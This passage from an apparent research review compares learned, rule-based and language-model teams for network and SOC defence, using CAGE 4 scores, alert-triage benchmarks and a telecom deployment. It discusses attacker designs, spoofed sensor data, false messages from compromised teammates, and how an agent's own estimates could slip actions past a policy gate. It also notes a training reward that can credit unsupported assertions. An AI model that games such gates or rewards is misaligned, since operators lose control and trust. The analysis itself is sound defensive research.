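A published score usually comes from one set of trained weights, and retraining can produce a different score. When Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP three times, it scored −316.72, −218.71 and −189.97. The best run matched the released version, and the worst fell 125 points short. A separate group, which built an attack framework called Trident, retrained KEEP once and got −202.34.

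Variation between training runs is a more serious problem for comparisons than noise in evaluation. A lucky training run could account for the gap of about 60 points between KEEP and H-MARL Expert, as well as ACDZero's smaller lead over KEEP. Rice and colleagues didn't retrain H-MARL, so we don't know how much its scores vary between training runs.

Small choices in training, such as when to stop, can also reverse a ranking. KEEP's program skips the steps in which a defender is busy and adds the rewards from those steps to the defender's next decision. Rice and colleagues trained four pairs of teams, using this method for only one team in each pair. After 100 updates, the team without it was ahead in all four pairs, by at least 454 points. From 200 updates onward, that team was behind in all four.

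Hand-written rules don't have this source of variation, because they involve no training. Their scores still depend on the random events in each episode.

### Against other attackers

Everyone in the competition faced the same scripted attacker, whose code is public. To test how much the two reference defenders depended on facing that attacker, Rice and colleagues wrote another, called Wrecker. It has the same actions as the standard attacker but chooses them with different probabilities. It tries an exploit on a newly scanned host with probability 80% instead of 50%, and once it has a foothold, it tries to gain full control with probability 90% instead of 50%. On a host it fully controls, it nearly always attacks services instead of exploring further. When it picks its next host, it gives 64% of the weight to hosts it already controls.

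KEEP fell from −187.32 to −1,115.65 and H-MARL Expert from −136.43 to −842.76, roughly six times the loss in both cases. Intermediate versions of the attacker show where KEEP's losses came from:

| Attacker | KEEP's score |
|---|---|
| Six attackers aimed at particular deployed zones | −98.52 to −127.31 |
| Standard attacker | −187.32 |
| Wrecker's actions, but hosts chosen at random | −316.62 |
| The same, with 16% of the weight on hosts it controls | −539.17 |
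| 32% | −773.08 |
| 48% | −928.16 |
| 64% (Wrecker) | −1,115.65 |

KEEP's score fell by about 130 points when the attacker attacked faster, and by about 800 more when it also went back to the same hosts. The standard attacker spreads its time over every host it has found, so overlooking one machine does little damage. Wrecker keeps attacking that machine until a defender restores it. A different attacker isn't always harder to defend against. In the first row, KEEP did better against all six zone-specific attackers, which came from Trident.

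Much of the damage from Wrecker was preventable. Rice and colleagues also wrote a simple rule-based team that can see which hosts are compromised and restores them, and it scored −274.88 against Wrecker. This result shows that the available actions were good enough to limit the damage, and that KEEP and H-MARL Expert lost most of their points by not finding compromised hosts or not acting on them in time. It doesn't show that rules are more robust than learning, because no real defender has such information.

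H-MARL Expert's advantage over KEEP is easier to interpret against Wrecker than under standard conditions, because restore charges make up less than 7% of either defender's loss. H-MARL Expert is still well ahead, by 273 points.

We don't know how the winning rules would do against Wrecker. Kiely and colleagues ran the top four teams' best entries against stealthier and more aggressive attackers, but Wrecker came later, and the rules aren't available to test. In the audit, a team using simpler rules scored −372.64 against Wrecker with help from the supervisor that sees the true state. This team analysed a host after one alert and restored it after two, or as soon as it found a malicious file. With the same kind of help, H-MARL Expert scored −427.96 and KEEP −490.72. This is only weak evidence for the simpler rules, because the supervisor may have helped some teams more than others and the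 rules weren't tested without it.

A learned team can at least be trained further against a new attacker. Rice and colleagues did this with KEEP, three times for each of two attackers. The three versions trained against Wrecker improved against it by 25.5, 72.4 and 109.3 points on average. But Wrecker had added 928 points to KEEP's loss, so the best version recovered only about 12% of that. Of the three trained against the attacker version with 32% of the weight on controlled hosts, one improved against it by 69.8 points and the other two got worse, by 52.1 and 124.2 points.

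### Do several defenders beat one?

We can't tell from the CAGE 4 scores whether a team would beat a single defender, because every team in the table has at least five members. Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group designed the challenge to require several agents to coordinate and communicate. The scores compare ways of running a team, so a better score for H-MARL than for KEEP isn't evidence that either would beat a single defender.

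In theory, a single program that receives everything the five defenders observe and can use all their tools at once can do at least as well as the team, because it can copy whatever the five would have done. It may also find something better. A team can only do better for practical reasons related to training and access.

The case looks different if the single defender can only do one thing at a time. KEEP completes 77.1 restores and 102.6 removals in an average episode. At five and three steps each, that is

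77.1 × 5 + 102.6 × 3 = 693 steps of work,

and an episode has 500 steps. One defender working alone could not do it. However, many of KEEP's actions hit clean machines. By the simulator's true state, only 45.6% of its restores and 24.1% of its removals were on a host that the attacker held. The rule-based team with perfect information ordered 73.8 restores per episode against Wrecker, which comes to 369 steps. A single defender would have had time for that many, though infected hosts would have had to wait their turn and the attacker could have spread in the meantime. Working in parallel is therefore valuable partly because defenders so often act on the wrong host.

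Agents can also work in parallel without coordinating. King and colleagues trained KEEP's five policies independently, and PUNCH Cyber's rule-based defenders cleaned up their own zones without needing anything from their neighbours. Teams can evidently do well in CAGE 4 with very little coordination, so these scores are weak evidence about whether coordination helps.

A direct test would compare three arrangements on the same network: one program that can take only one action at a time, one program that can act in every zone at once, and five separate defenders. Comparing the first two would measure the value of working in parallel, and comparing the last two would measure the effect of dividing up the decisions. Researchers would also need to repeat the test with part of the network cut off, since separate defenders should have the clearest advantage there.

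### Reasons for learning and reasons for rules

One argument for continuing with learned defenders is that the competition suited hand-written rules unusually well. The penalties are published, the phases follow a known schedule and anyone can read the attacker's script. A careful programmer can use this information to write good rules, but an organisation facing real intruders has no such script. Programmers also have to rewrite rules when the network or its priorities change, whereas a learned defender can in principle adapt through more training. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* describes a learned defender meant to handle networks of different sizes without retraining.

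The evidence for this argument is still fairly weak. The learned defenders had the same advantage as the programmers, since they trained against the attacker later used to test them. More training helped only a little against Wrecker. The winning rules also coped well with changing layouts. Silva reports that with the size of the network held constant, the best score was −101 ± 36, only about 12 points better than in the standard setting.

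Rules scored best, and they also have practical advantages. People can read them, so they can correct a single faulty rule and know what has changed, whereas retraining a policy may change its behaviour everywhere. Many SOCs already run playbooks, so better rules would fit into their existing procedures. But a contest against one known attacker hardly tests how rules handle situations that nobody foresaw, which is their main weakness.

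For now, combining hand-written rules with learning looks most promising. H-MARL Expert, which has the best score of any defender that others can run, follows a written rule where the evidence is clear and a trained policy otherwise. HC-MARL also benefits from the combination. Its designers restrict which actions it may choose according to signs of compromise, and when they removed the restriction, its score fell from −146.2 to −388.5. In both designs, a few lines of expert knowledge improved the result by more than most changes to the learning method have. A SOC trying learned defenders could reasonably start by writing down the decisions its analysts already agree on, then train a policy only for the rest.

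## How do teams of language-model agents share security work?

When language-model agents divide security work by task, one agent usually decides what kind of investigation an alert needs, others gather evidence, and another reaches a verdict. In two studies of triage using recorded alerts, teams organised this way did better than single agents. One study also tested the roles separately, and most of the improvement appeared before a second agent had reviewed anything. Evidence about how such teams respond to attacks comes from a small test in CAGE 4 and from one engineer's account of his company's system.

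### How CORTEX divides an investigation

*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) divides alert triage among four kinds of agent. An orchestrator runs the process and checks each handover. A behaviour-analysis agent reads the alert and chooses one or more of seven workflows, such as those for unusual cloud logins, new user accounts or command-line activity. Each workflow has its own evidence agent, which searches logs and user records and applies set criteria. For example, the geographic workflow escalates an alert if the same account logs in from places more than 500 miles apart in less time than the journey would take. A reasoning agent then compares the findings, reaches a verdict and writes a report.

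In the fake-login example, the behaviour-analysis agent might choose the cloud-login and command-line workflows. One evidence agent would compare the login with the account's history while another examined the script. If either escalated the alert, the reasoning agent would have to escalate it too. This rule catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. If three workflows each wrongly escalate 5% of harmless alerts, and their mistakes are independent, the team wrongly escalates 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, of them.

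The dataset covers several thousand investigations from working SOCs, across about ten kinds of scenario. Each record contains the alert, the analyst's searches and their results, and the final decision. Wei and colleagues compared CORTEX with two single agents. One received only the alert, and the other had the same tools and tool-call limit as CORTEX.

They measured accuracy mainly by F1, which combines precision (the share of escalated alerts that needed action) with recall (the share of alerts needing action that the system escalated):

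F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

| | One agent, no tools | One agent with tools | CORTEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on alerts that needed action | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| F1 on the other alerts | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| F1 on the reason for dismissing an alert | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Reported false-positive rate | 29.8% | 24.9% | 14.2% |
| Tokens (pieces of words) per alert | 2,100 | 4,152 | 23,600 |
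| Tool calls per alert | 0 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Median time per alert | 28 s | 44.6 s | 152.4 s |

CORTEX was clearly more accurate, but the comparison doesn't show that dividing the work was the reason. CORTEX used nearly six times as many tokens as the single agent with tools. Its evidence agents also followed calibrated criteria for each workflow. The single agents' prompts included instructions and worked examples but, as described, not those criteria. A fairer comparison would give a single agent the same criteria and token budget.

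The false-positive rate is also hard to interpret. Read literally, Wei and colleagues' definition counts alerts that the system wrongly dismissed, which are missed attacks rather than false alarms. The main text doesn't name the underlying model or give the number of test alerts, so it's hard to judge how much of the gap could be due to chance.

### Three ways to share what agents find

A team's designers have to decide what each agent can read.

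With a shared record, every agent reads everything the others have written and adds to it. An agent can then connect a script on a workstation with failed logins on a file server, even if other agents found them. But it also reads the others' conclusions, including any that are wrong. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) reports that most multi-agent investigation systems share context this way.

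In a team with a coordinator, agents send their results to one agent that decides what to pass on. CORTEX is closer to this arrangement. Each agent has less to read, and people can log every handover. However, if the coordinator leaves out the failed logins, the agents after it won't know they happened.

Agents can also investigate the whole alert separately, with a program merging their verdicts at the end. They can't mislead each other, but they can't build on each other's findings either. The result then depends heavily on the merging rule. If three agents each recognise an attack with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent, a majority recognises it with probability

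*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

At *p* = 70%, the majority is right 78% of the time. At *p* = 40%, it is right only 35% of the time, because when each agent is usually wrong, voting makes a wrong answer more likely to win.

Tsegai and colleagues tested majority voting as one of five ways to organise a single model, GPT-4.1. They used 1,247 alerts, 225 of which belonged to an attack. Three runs with a majority vote caught 46% of the attack alerts. The study's totals imply that one run of the same method caught about 48%, so voting tripled the work without catching more attack alerts.

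Escalating an alert whenever any of the five methods did so would have caught 199 of the 225 attack alerts (88%), compared with 60% for the best single method. It would also have escalated 143 of the 1,022 harmless alerts. Its F1 would have been 0.70, slightly below the best single method's 0.74, but an organisation more worried about missed attacks than wasted analyst time might still prefer it.

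### How an early error spreads

Suppose the first agent in a team searches the file server's logs for the stolen account but looks at the wrong hour. It finds nothing and writes "no activity on other machines, probably routine administration" in the shared record. The next agent reads this and doesn't search the file server again. The last agent sees that two earlier agents agree and closes the alert, even though the team has made only one search, of the wrong hour.

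The error can grow even if every agent reasons sensibly about what it reads. Suppose the probability of compromise was 20% before the search, and an empty result is twice as likely if the attacker hasn't touched the server. The empty result lowers the odds of compromise from 1:4 to 1:8, or 11%. If the second agent treats the first agent's conclusion as new evidence of the same strength, the odds fall to 1:16, or 6%. If the third agent does the same, they fall to 1:32, or 3%. That is below the 5% break-even point in the earlier restore example, so the team would leave the attacker in place because it had counted one empty search three times.

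A coordinator doesn't remove this risk. If CORTEX's behaviour-analysis agent chose the wrong workflow, the evidence agents would investigate the wrong question, and the reasoning agent would receive findings that agreed with each other but were irrelevant.

Earlier studies of general reasoning and coordination tasks found that agents conform to previous answers and that an early error spreads through the agents' shared state. Tsegai and colleagues, who cite those studies, measured a related effect in security agents that review their own work.

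### Reviewing a decision in the same context

The benchmark replays four days of recorded network activity through a SIEM. Each system tested starts with one alert and has to choose what to search for before it escalates or dismisses the alert. Two of the five methods add a review of the decision. In Self-Refine, the model criticises and revises its own decision. In Chain-of-Verification, it writes questions to check its decision and answers them before finalising it. In both, the model can still read the reasoning that led to its original decision.

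| | Self-Refine | Chain-of-Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions corrected | 16 | 25 |
| Right decisions made wrong | 79 | 132 |
| F1 before the review | 0.665 | 0.669 |
| F1 after the review | 0.550 | 0.371 |

The Self-Refine review escalated harmless alerts, raising false alarms from 8 to 65, while the Chain-of-Verification review dismissed attacks, reducing the number caught from 121 to 67. In 74 of the 95 cases where Self-Refine changed its decision, it had retrieved no new records and had only reinterpreted what it had already read.

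The result is indirect evidence about teams because one agent was rereading its own reasoning. Agents with different instructions might review each other more critically, or they might defer to each other.

The study also found the wrong-hour problem from the example. An agent that searched step by step dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, but 30.3% when at least one did. More searching didn't reliably help. The simplest method, with at most three tool calls and no review, had the highest F1 score and used the fewest tokens, but it missed 40% of the attack alerts.

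### A separate challenger and judge

Tsegai and colleagues designed a team called AIDA to avoid these errors. A Strategist decides what to search for, and an ordinary program runs the searches. The results go into a record that agents can add to but not overwrite. The program labels an empty result differently from a failed search, so an agent can't easily confuse the two.

The Strategist must then commit to a verdict and cite the evidence for it. An Adversary sees the verdict and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning, and looks for contradictions or gaps. Finally, a Judge decides or asks for another round of searches. The Judge needs stronger grounds to dismiss an alert than to escalate it, because a dismissed alert may never get a second look.

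On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA reached an F1 of 0.958 and missed 3.1% of the attack alerts. Each alert took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents. To find out which roles mattered, the researchers removed some of them and tested the rest on 300 alerts, including 54 from attacks. The counts in the table are calculated from the reported precision and recall.

| Roles | Attack alerts caught (of 54) | False alarms (of 246) | F1 | Tokens per alert |
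|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist only | 50 | 5 | 0.917 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 51 | 9 | 0.895 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 52 | 4 | 0.946 | 15,383 |
| All three | 50 | 1 | 0.952 | 36,988 |

The Strategist alone was far better than any of the five earlier methods. Adding the other two roles removed four false alarms, caught no more attacks and used over five times as many tokens. The difference in F1 between the Strategist and the full team could be due to chance. In the main test, the Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times and was always right, but only to cancel false alarms, never to flag an attack that the Strategist had dismissed.

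AIDA is therefore better evidence for careful searching and clear standards of proof than for adding agents. But its results support separating the challenger from the judge, because false alarms rose from one to nine when the Adversary made the final decision itself.

The test was also easier than it appears from the scores. Two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A playbook that escalated alerts from those two rules and dismissed everything else would have had an F1 of 0.989, higher than AIDA's. Nobody would know in advance to use that playbook on a new network, and it would do badly where ordinary users cause such errors. But the researchers calibrated AIDA's instructions on 170 other alerts from the same scenario, so the agents may have benefited from how uniform the attack was. AIDA caught one of the five attack alerts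 that came from other activity.

The results are more reassuring in a second scenario with more varied attacks, where AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms among 317 harmless ones. In the case it missed, the Strategist searched for a web address that occurred only once in the attack and found only the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge then agreed with its verdict. Hiding the Strategist's reasoning from the other two agents stops them from copying it, but they still depend on the evidence the Strategist chose to collect.

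The underlying model mattered more than the number of roles. With the same team structure, five openly available models had F1 scores ranging from 0.098 to 0.952. In further rounds, the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, corrected 18 wrong decisions but made 33 correct ones wrong.

### Language models beside learned defenders

In triage, a team recommends whether someone should respond. Castro and colleagues tested whether language models could also choose the response by putting them into CAGE 4 with the eight-bit messages described earlier. In their mixed team, one language-model agent defended headquarters and four KEEP defenders covered the other zones.

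At each step, a program turned the agent's observation into a short text that gave the mission phase, the agent's last action and its status, teammates' messages, and any suspicious activity. The model replied with an action and a reason. Its prompt described a cybersecurity expert defending a network and didn't mention the simulation or its penalties. Each step began a new exchange, so the model had no record of what it had seen or done apart from its last action.

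A team of five agents using GPT-4o-mini scored an average of −2,547 against several versions of the attacker, compared with −493 for five KEEP defenders. When the attacker focused on stopping services, the language-model team did worse than no defence at all. Each test had only two episodes, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap between the teams.

The set-up explains some of it. KEEP had trained on the penalties, while the language models weren't given them. The prompt included a warning that restoring a machine would disrupt users, and the agent that Castro and colleagues examined most closely avoided restores. That agent also had no option to wait while an earlier action finished. In 93 of 499 decisions, it was troubleshooting a failed decoy or analysis. The model also interpreted "remove" as disconnecting the machine until the researchers defined the term.

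This agent did act on its teammates' messages, removing processes or blocking traffic when one of them reported a possible compromise. As with the all-KEEP team, there was no test without messages, so it is unclear whether these responses improved the score.

The main tests used only models from 2024 or early 2025. The slowest model in the mixed team, o3-mini, did best, which suggests that stronger models would do better. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what a 2026 model could do.

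Speed may be a more lasting problem. A test took 45 seconds with five KEEP defenders and 4,705 seconds with five language-model agents, even with the fastest model. At that rate, the competition's 100 episodes would take at least 65 hours, far over the three-hour limit. Newer models that reason for longer before answering could widen the gap. Language models look better suited to slower decisions, such as whether to investigate an alert, while a playbook or a learned defender handles the step-by-step actions.

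### Training one member of the team

The language-model agents in CORTEX, AIDA and the teams of Castro and colleagues follow prompts and have no training specific to their roles. In *I2C-GRPO*, Zloof, Shuster and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train one member of a four-agent team that triages alerts about distributed denial-of-service (flooding) attacks.

In one team, a context agent collects the first evidence. A triage agent then asks a question or gives a verdict, and a question-answering agent searches the recorded traffic for answers. A critique agent accepts the verdict or sends it back for more work. All four agents share one growing conversation. Only the triage agent learns, using a small 4-billion-parameter model. Keeping its teammates fixed avoids non-stationarity, the constant change in teammates' behaviour that makes teams of learned defenders hard to train,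 but it also means the other agents don't learn to work with the triage agent.

Credit assignment is difficult because a correct verdict after four questions doesn't show which question helped, and testing every possible question by running a whole investigation would be slow. Zloof and colleagues instead froze earlier investigations at each point where the triage agent had to act. Three large models proposed the next step, another model listed the findings those proposals were meant to uncover, and three models ranked the findings by importance.

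In a list of *K* findings, the one ranked *k* has the weight

(*K* + 1 − *k*)².

With three findings, the weights are 9, 4 and 1, so a question aimed at the most important finding scores 9/14 (0.64) and one aimed at both of the others scores 5/14 (0.36). During training, the triage agent suggests eight actions at each frozen point but never carries them out. Training makes the actions that score above the group's average more likely. The agent also gets a small bonus for asking a question instead of concluding, which discourages it from stopping too early.

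Zloof and colleagues trained the agent on one public dataset and tested it on 1,400 alerts from another. Over three training runs, it averaged an F1 of 0.869, compared with 0.810 when every finding had the same weight. It wrongly flagged 4.9% of harmless alerts, while the larger GPT-5-mini flagged 16.4% in the same role.

In this test, 29% of the alerts were real, a far higher share than most SOCs see. The reported scores imply that the agent caught about 86% of the attack alerts. If only one alert in fifty were real, the agent would correctly escalate about 170 of every 10,000 alerts and wrongly escalate about 480. Nearly three in four escalations would be false alarms, but analysts would have about 650 alerts to read instead of 10,000.

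Zloof and colleagues acknowledge that their reward can give the triage agent credit for asserting a finding before any evidence supports it. The critique agent checks the final verdict but not the reasoning that led to it, so an unsupported claim could stay in the team's shared conversation and influence what the agents do next. The results cover only one family of attacks, and the test attack was a simple flood.

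### A deployment at a telecoms operator

InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations* describes a team of agents that works on a large operator's 5G core, the central part of a mobile network. Its author, Orange security architect Willem Berroubache, appears to describe the same system in *Why cloud native belongs at the heart of agentic AI* (2026), a post for the Cloud Native Computing Foundation.

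A conventional statistical model first scores the incoming data and passes on only unusual events, because sending everything to language models would be too slow and expensive. A triage agent then classifies the event, with help from a context agent that looks up the affected equipment. If the pattern is new, the triage agent simultaneously asks a detection agent to write a rule that would catch it next time and a response agent to propose how to contain it. Both proposals go to a reviewer agent.

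The agents send each other structured messages that point to records instead of copying them. The detection agent can read the equipment's record itself rather than relying on the triage agent's summary. This should help contain early errors, although the message also includes the triage agent's estimate of how unusual the event is. Every message carries a case identifier. According to CNCF, this let the team reconstruct one automated decision in about fifteen minutes instead of a day.

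The reviewer submits each proposal to a fixed policy, written as code, rather than relying on a language model's judgement of what is safe. The policy approves the proposal, rejects it or sends it to a person. In the article's sample policy, the system can carry out a containment action by itself only if the action is reversible, would affect at most 0.2% of customer traffic and has a confidence of at least 90%. Actions on some equipment always go to a person. Help Net Security's *When your AI assistant has the keys to production* (2026) reports on a survey that recommends the same separation, in which the model drafts a change and a gate that it can't bypass decides whether to apply it.

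The policy is predictable, but two of the numbers it checks are unpredictable estimates from the agent that proposes the action. That agent estimates how much traffic the action would affect and how confident to be. If the response agent badly underestimates the disruption, the policy will approve the action based on that error. Berroubache says he would now add a second reviewer to check afterwards whether each action had the expected effect, which would at least reveal such mistakes.

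The sample policy's code also automatically rejects any action that would affect too much traffic, although the article describes such actions as going to a person. Containing a serious intrusion might well require exceeding the limit, so an analyst should probably see the proposal.

Berroubache claims that the system cut the average times to detect and respond to incidents by about 40% each. He also claims that it generated more than 80 detection rules autonomously and cut the human work needed to produce a rule from three hours to fifteen minutes. These figures come from internal measurements against the operator's previous system, and no third party has checked them. In a June 2026 CNCF post, he still described the platform as under development, with a rollout under way and faster detection as a goal, so the figures may reflect limited use.

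Even if accurate, these results compare a new system with an old one. The new system added the statistical filter, automatic rule-writing and the policy gate as well as the agents, and InfoQ gives no results for a single agent with the same filter and gate.

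## How can defenders that are not colluding still do harm together?

Defenders that all pursue the objective they were given can still damage the network they protect. They may respond so often that they disrupt more work than they save, undo each other's actions, or act on false information that entered the team through one member. Simulator experiments have measured over-response. The other two failures have been studied less in network defence, though researchers have studied false information in teams of trained agents more generally.

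### Too many responses

A restore that makes sense for one defender can be harmful when several defenders restore at once. Suppose two servers in different zones run the same service, so users can keep working if one goes down, and each server has its own defender. If each server is offline for restores 5% of the time and the defenders act on unrelated alerts, both servers are down 0.25% of the time. But if shared false alerts, such as those from a software update, made both defenders always restore at the same time, the service would be unavailable 5% of the time. That is twenty times as often, even though neither defender restored its server more often.

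Silva measured over-response in CAGE 4 by setting three limits per episode for the whole team: 50 restores, 20 firewall changes, and 10 restores ordered when the defender could see no alert. These are stress-test thresholds, and a real SOC would set its own. The reward-only teams averaged 311 to 430 restores, and all of them broke the restore limit in every episode.

Those averages overstate how many machines went offline, because they count orders, and the simulator discards any order given to a busy defender. A team that chose at random among valid actions averaged 426 restore orders but could have completed about 208 restores at most. Its five defenders have 2,500 turns between them in an episode, a restore takes five turns, and the team also spends turns on analyses, removals and decoys, each of which it picks as often as a restore. The learned teams' averages probably include many discarded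 orders too.

### A penalty that adapts during training

Silva's remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward for each limit that the team exceeds. Training looks for the joint policy π that maximises

*J*(π) − Σ λₖ (*C*ₖ(π) − *B*ₖ).

Here *J* is the expected reward, *B*ₖ is one of the three limits, *C*ₖ is the average number of actions per episode that count towards it, and λₖ is the weight of the penalty. The weight starts at zero. After each batch of episodes, the training program changes it to

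max(0, λₖ + 0.01 × (average count − *B*ₖ)).

The weight therefore rises while the team is over the limit and falls once it is under, so nobody has to guess the right penalty beforehand.

Suppose the first batch averages 355 restores. The weight rises to 0.01 × (355 − 50) = 3.05, so the team now loses about three points more per restore than the simulator deducts. In the earlier example of a suspicious server in Operational Zone A, restoring was worthwhile in Phase 1 if the probability of compromise was above 35%. The extra penalty raises that threshold to 66%. In Phase 2A, when the zone's work is urgent, the threshold rises only from 26% to 29%, so the penalty mainly discourages restores that would have gained the team little.

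Silva combined this penalty with a hard stop. Once the team has used up a limit, the program blocks any further action that counts towards it. The table compares the results, including those of a more elaborate design, ACD³-GAT, which also forecasts how an intrusion might spread.

| Team | Mean score | Restore orders per episode | Episodes over the limit of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | −6,792 | 0 | 0% |
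| Random valid actions | −5,149 | 426.1 | 100% |
| Simple reactive rules | −8,124 | 115.9 | 100% |
| MAPPO with a graph network, reward only | −3,979 | 355.4 | 100% |
| The same, with penalty and hard stop | −6,992 | 15.5 | 0.3% |
| ACD³-GAT | −8,144 | 48.2 | 13.8% |

With the penalty and the hard stop, the MAPPO team went over the restore limit in only 2 of 600 episodes. But it lost about 3,000 more points per episode than the same design trained on reward alone, and it scored slightly worse than a team that did nothing. Silva argues that nobody could deploy a team that always breaks its limits, however well it scores. That is reasonable, but a team that does nothing also stays within the limits. The experiment shows that limits can restrain a team, but not that the restrained team can still defend the network.

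It is also unclear how much the adaptive penalty contributed. The 600 episodes appear to be the training episodes for the three copies of the team, 200 for each. If so, the penalty's weight was still zero in the earliest episodes, and the hard stop must have been the main reason the team kept to the limit then. To separate the two effects, Silva would need to train one team with only the penalty and another with only the stop, which he leaves for later work.

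The hard stop can fail when several defenders act at once, because it checks how much of the limit was left before the current step. If one restore is left and three defenders each order one in the same step, the program allows all three, and the team uses 52 restores against a limit of 50. This may be why ACD³-GAT went over the limit in 13.8% of episodes even though its average was below 50. The stop also needs a running total for the whole team, and a defender would not have that total if an attack had cut off its segment. A team that spent its restores on minor alerts in Phase 1 would have none left for the urgent phases.

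Silva's study has one author and uses one simulator, and its teams had very little training. KEEP's training program generates 200 episodes in its first eight updates. KEEP and H-MARL Expert scored thousands of points better than any team in Silva's table. KEEP makes about 77 restores per episode, so it would still usually exceed a limit of 50. H-MARL Expert makes about 37, which would be under the limit on average even without a penalty for exceeding it. Much of the over-response Silva found may therefore come from stopping training early.

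Silva also tested the trained teams against an attacker that learned to exploit them. The restrained MAPPO team's score fell by at most 476 points, and the reward-only team's by up to 1,147. The restrained team was already scoring about as badly as no defence, so its score had less room to fall, and the smaller drop does not show that it was more robust.

### Rewards that make penalties unnecessary

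Another approach is to simplify the reward. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) trained single defenders with different rewards in two simulators, 25 times for each setting. One simple reward gave a point for every step in which the attacker controlled no machine, and nothing otherwise. Defenders trained on simple rewards like this one lost fewer machines to the attacker than those trained on the usual mix of penalties. They also used costly actions sparingly, although the reward did not penalise them.

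The result depends on the defender earning the reward often enough to learn from it, which could be difficult for a team in CAGE 4. The H-MARL teams kept roughly 80% of machines clean, so they would rarely earn a reward for a completely clean network. When they did, the reward wouldn't show which of the five defenders had helped.

Operators can also adjust a defender after training. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, mix the trained policy with a second policy that scores actions by what the operator wants to protect:

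π = (1 − α) π_trained + α π_operator.

Suppose the trained policy has a 60% chance of restoring a server and a 20% chance of removing the malicious process, while the operator's policy, which favours keeping services online, has chances of 10% and 70%. With α at 0.5, the defender averages the two policies, giving a 35% chance of restoring the server and a 45% chance of removing the process. Operators can change α during an incident without retraining. The method worked on simulated networks of 16 to 61 machines, whereas adding the same priorities to the training reward failed on the larger networks. These tests again used single defenders. In a team, a lower chance of restoring in each zone would reduce the number of restores, but it wouldn't stop two defenders from taking down both copies of a service at once.

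### Actions that undo each other

In Silva's table, the team with simple reactive rules did worse than a team that did nothing. Silva attributes this to the team's restores, but the random team ordered nearly four times as many restores and scored about 3,000 points better. Blocking is a more likely cause. As described, the rules close a route when network alerts persist and never reopen it, so each block keeps interrupting legitimate users.

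A block can also stop a teammate from finishing its work. In the invented timeline below, defender A guards an office zone and defender B guards a server zone. The server zone holds the clean images that machines download when a defender restores them. As in CAGE 4, a restore takes five steps and a firewall change takes one, but CAGE 4 doesn't model the download.

| Step | Defender A | Defender B |
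|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds a malicious file on the office file server and starts a restore | Sees nothing unusual |
| 2 | Waits while the server downloads its image | Sees a large transfer to a machine with recent alerts, suspects theft and blocks the route |
| 3 | Sees the download stop, suspects sabotage and reopens the route | Waits |
| 4 | Starts the restore again | Sees its block disappear and the transfer resume, suspects that the attacker controls the firewall and blocks the route again |
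| 5 | Reopens the route | Starts restoring the image store, in case the attacker is there |
| 6–9 | Cannot reach the image store | Continues the restore |
| 10–14 | Restores the file server, if B leaves the route open | Waits |

The first restore removed the intruder when it wiped the file server in step 1. After that, the defenders only damaged each other's work. The file server was offline for 14 steps instead of 5, and the image store was offline for 5 steps unnecessarily. Each defender's suspicion was reasonable given what it could see, because a teammate's action and an attacker's action can leave the same traces.

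Training a team together on a shared reward should discourage this, because every member loses points for the outage. Joint training would help much less if the defenders came from different suppliers, or if their owners updated one without retraining the other. In the tests by Contractor and colleagues, the blocking that defenders learned caused no such clash, because the teammate's clean-up didn't need the blocked route.

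A could prevent the clash in the example by announcing its restore in step 1. B would receive the warning in step 2 and could leave the route open. The message would need to identify the machine A was restoring and the traffic to expect, so the "busy" bit in the code that Castro and colleagues designed is too vague. Designers could also put one defender in charge of each route, or label each firewall change with the name of the defender that made it and an expiry time. Attackers could exploit such rules. For example, if B has to leave a route open for five steps because a teammate asked it to, an attacker who can imitate the teammate gets five steps of open access.

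CAGE 4 scores rarely show whether defenders are undoing each other's changes. In a further test of 100 episodes, Silva added a model that predicted when ACD³-GAT was about to exceed a limit. The team still averaged 105.2 firewall changes per episode and exceeded the limit of 20 in 31% of episodes. Since the other 69% had at most 20 changes each, the episodes over the limit must have averaged at least 295. Two defenders may have been reversing each other's changes, or a single defender may have been opening and closing the same route. Researchers could tell which happened from a log of who changed which route, and in what order.

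### A misled or compromised member

An attacker can mislead a defender by tampering with its sensor data, sending it false messages, or taking over a teammate. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (2023) notes that false messages can't affect a team whose members don't communicate. But a compromised member could still harm such a team through its actions, for example by leaving an intruder alone or reopening a route that the others need closed.

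#### False sensor data

*Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) describes attackers who make their activity look like ordinary administration and distort monitoring data, so that automated defences overreact or mistake normal behaviour for an attack. The defenders' response then causes an outage. Several defenders can make this worse by accepting each other's wrong account of the attack, much as language-model agents can repeat an early mistake in a shared record.

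Random errors are a poor test of this weakness. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (2019) found in experiments that adding random noise to a learned network defender's observations was not an effective attack, although earlier research had found it effective in settings with different observations and actions. CAGE 4's false alerts are also random, so a good score there is little evidence of how a team would cope with an attacker who chose which false alerts to raise.

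#### False messages

How much a defender should trust a message depends on how likely the sender is to be compromised. In the earlier example, a defender heard that an intruder was in Restricted Zone A, and blocking the route was worthwhile if the probability of that was above 44%. Assume that the probability was 10% before the message. Assume also that an honest sender reports an intruder 80% of the time when there is one and never when there isn't, while a compromised sender always reports one. If the sender is compromised with probability *c*, let

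*t* = 0.1 × [0.8(1 − *c*) + *c*]

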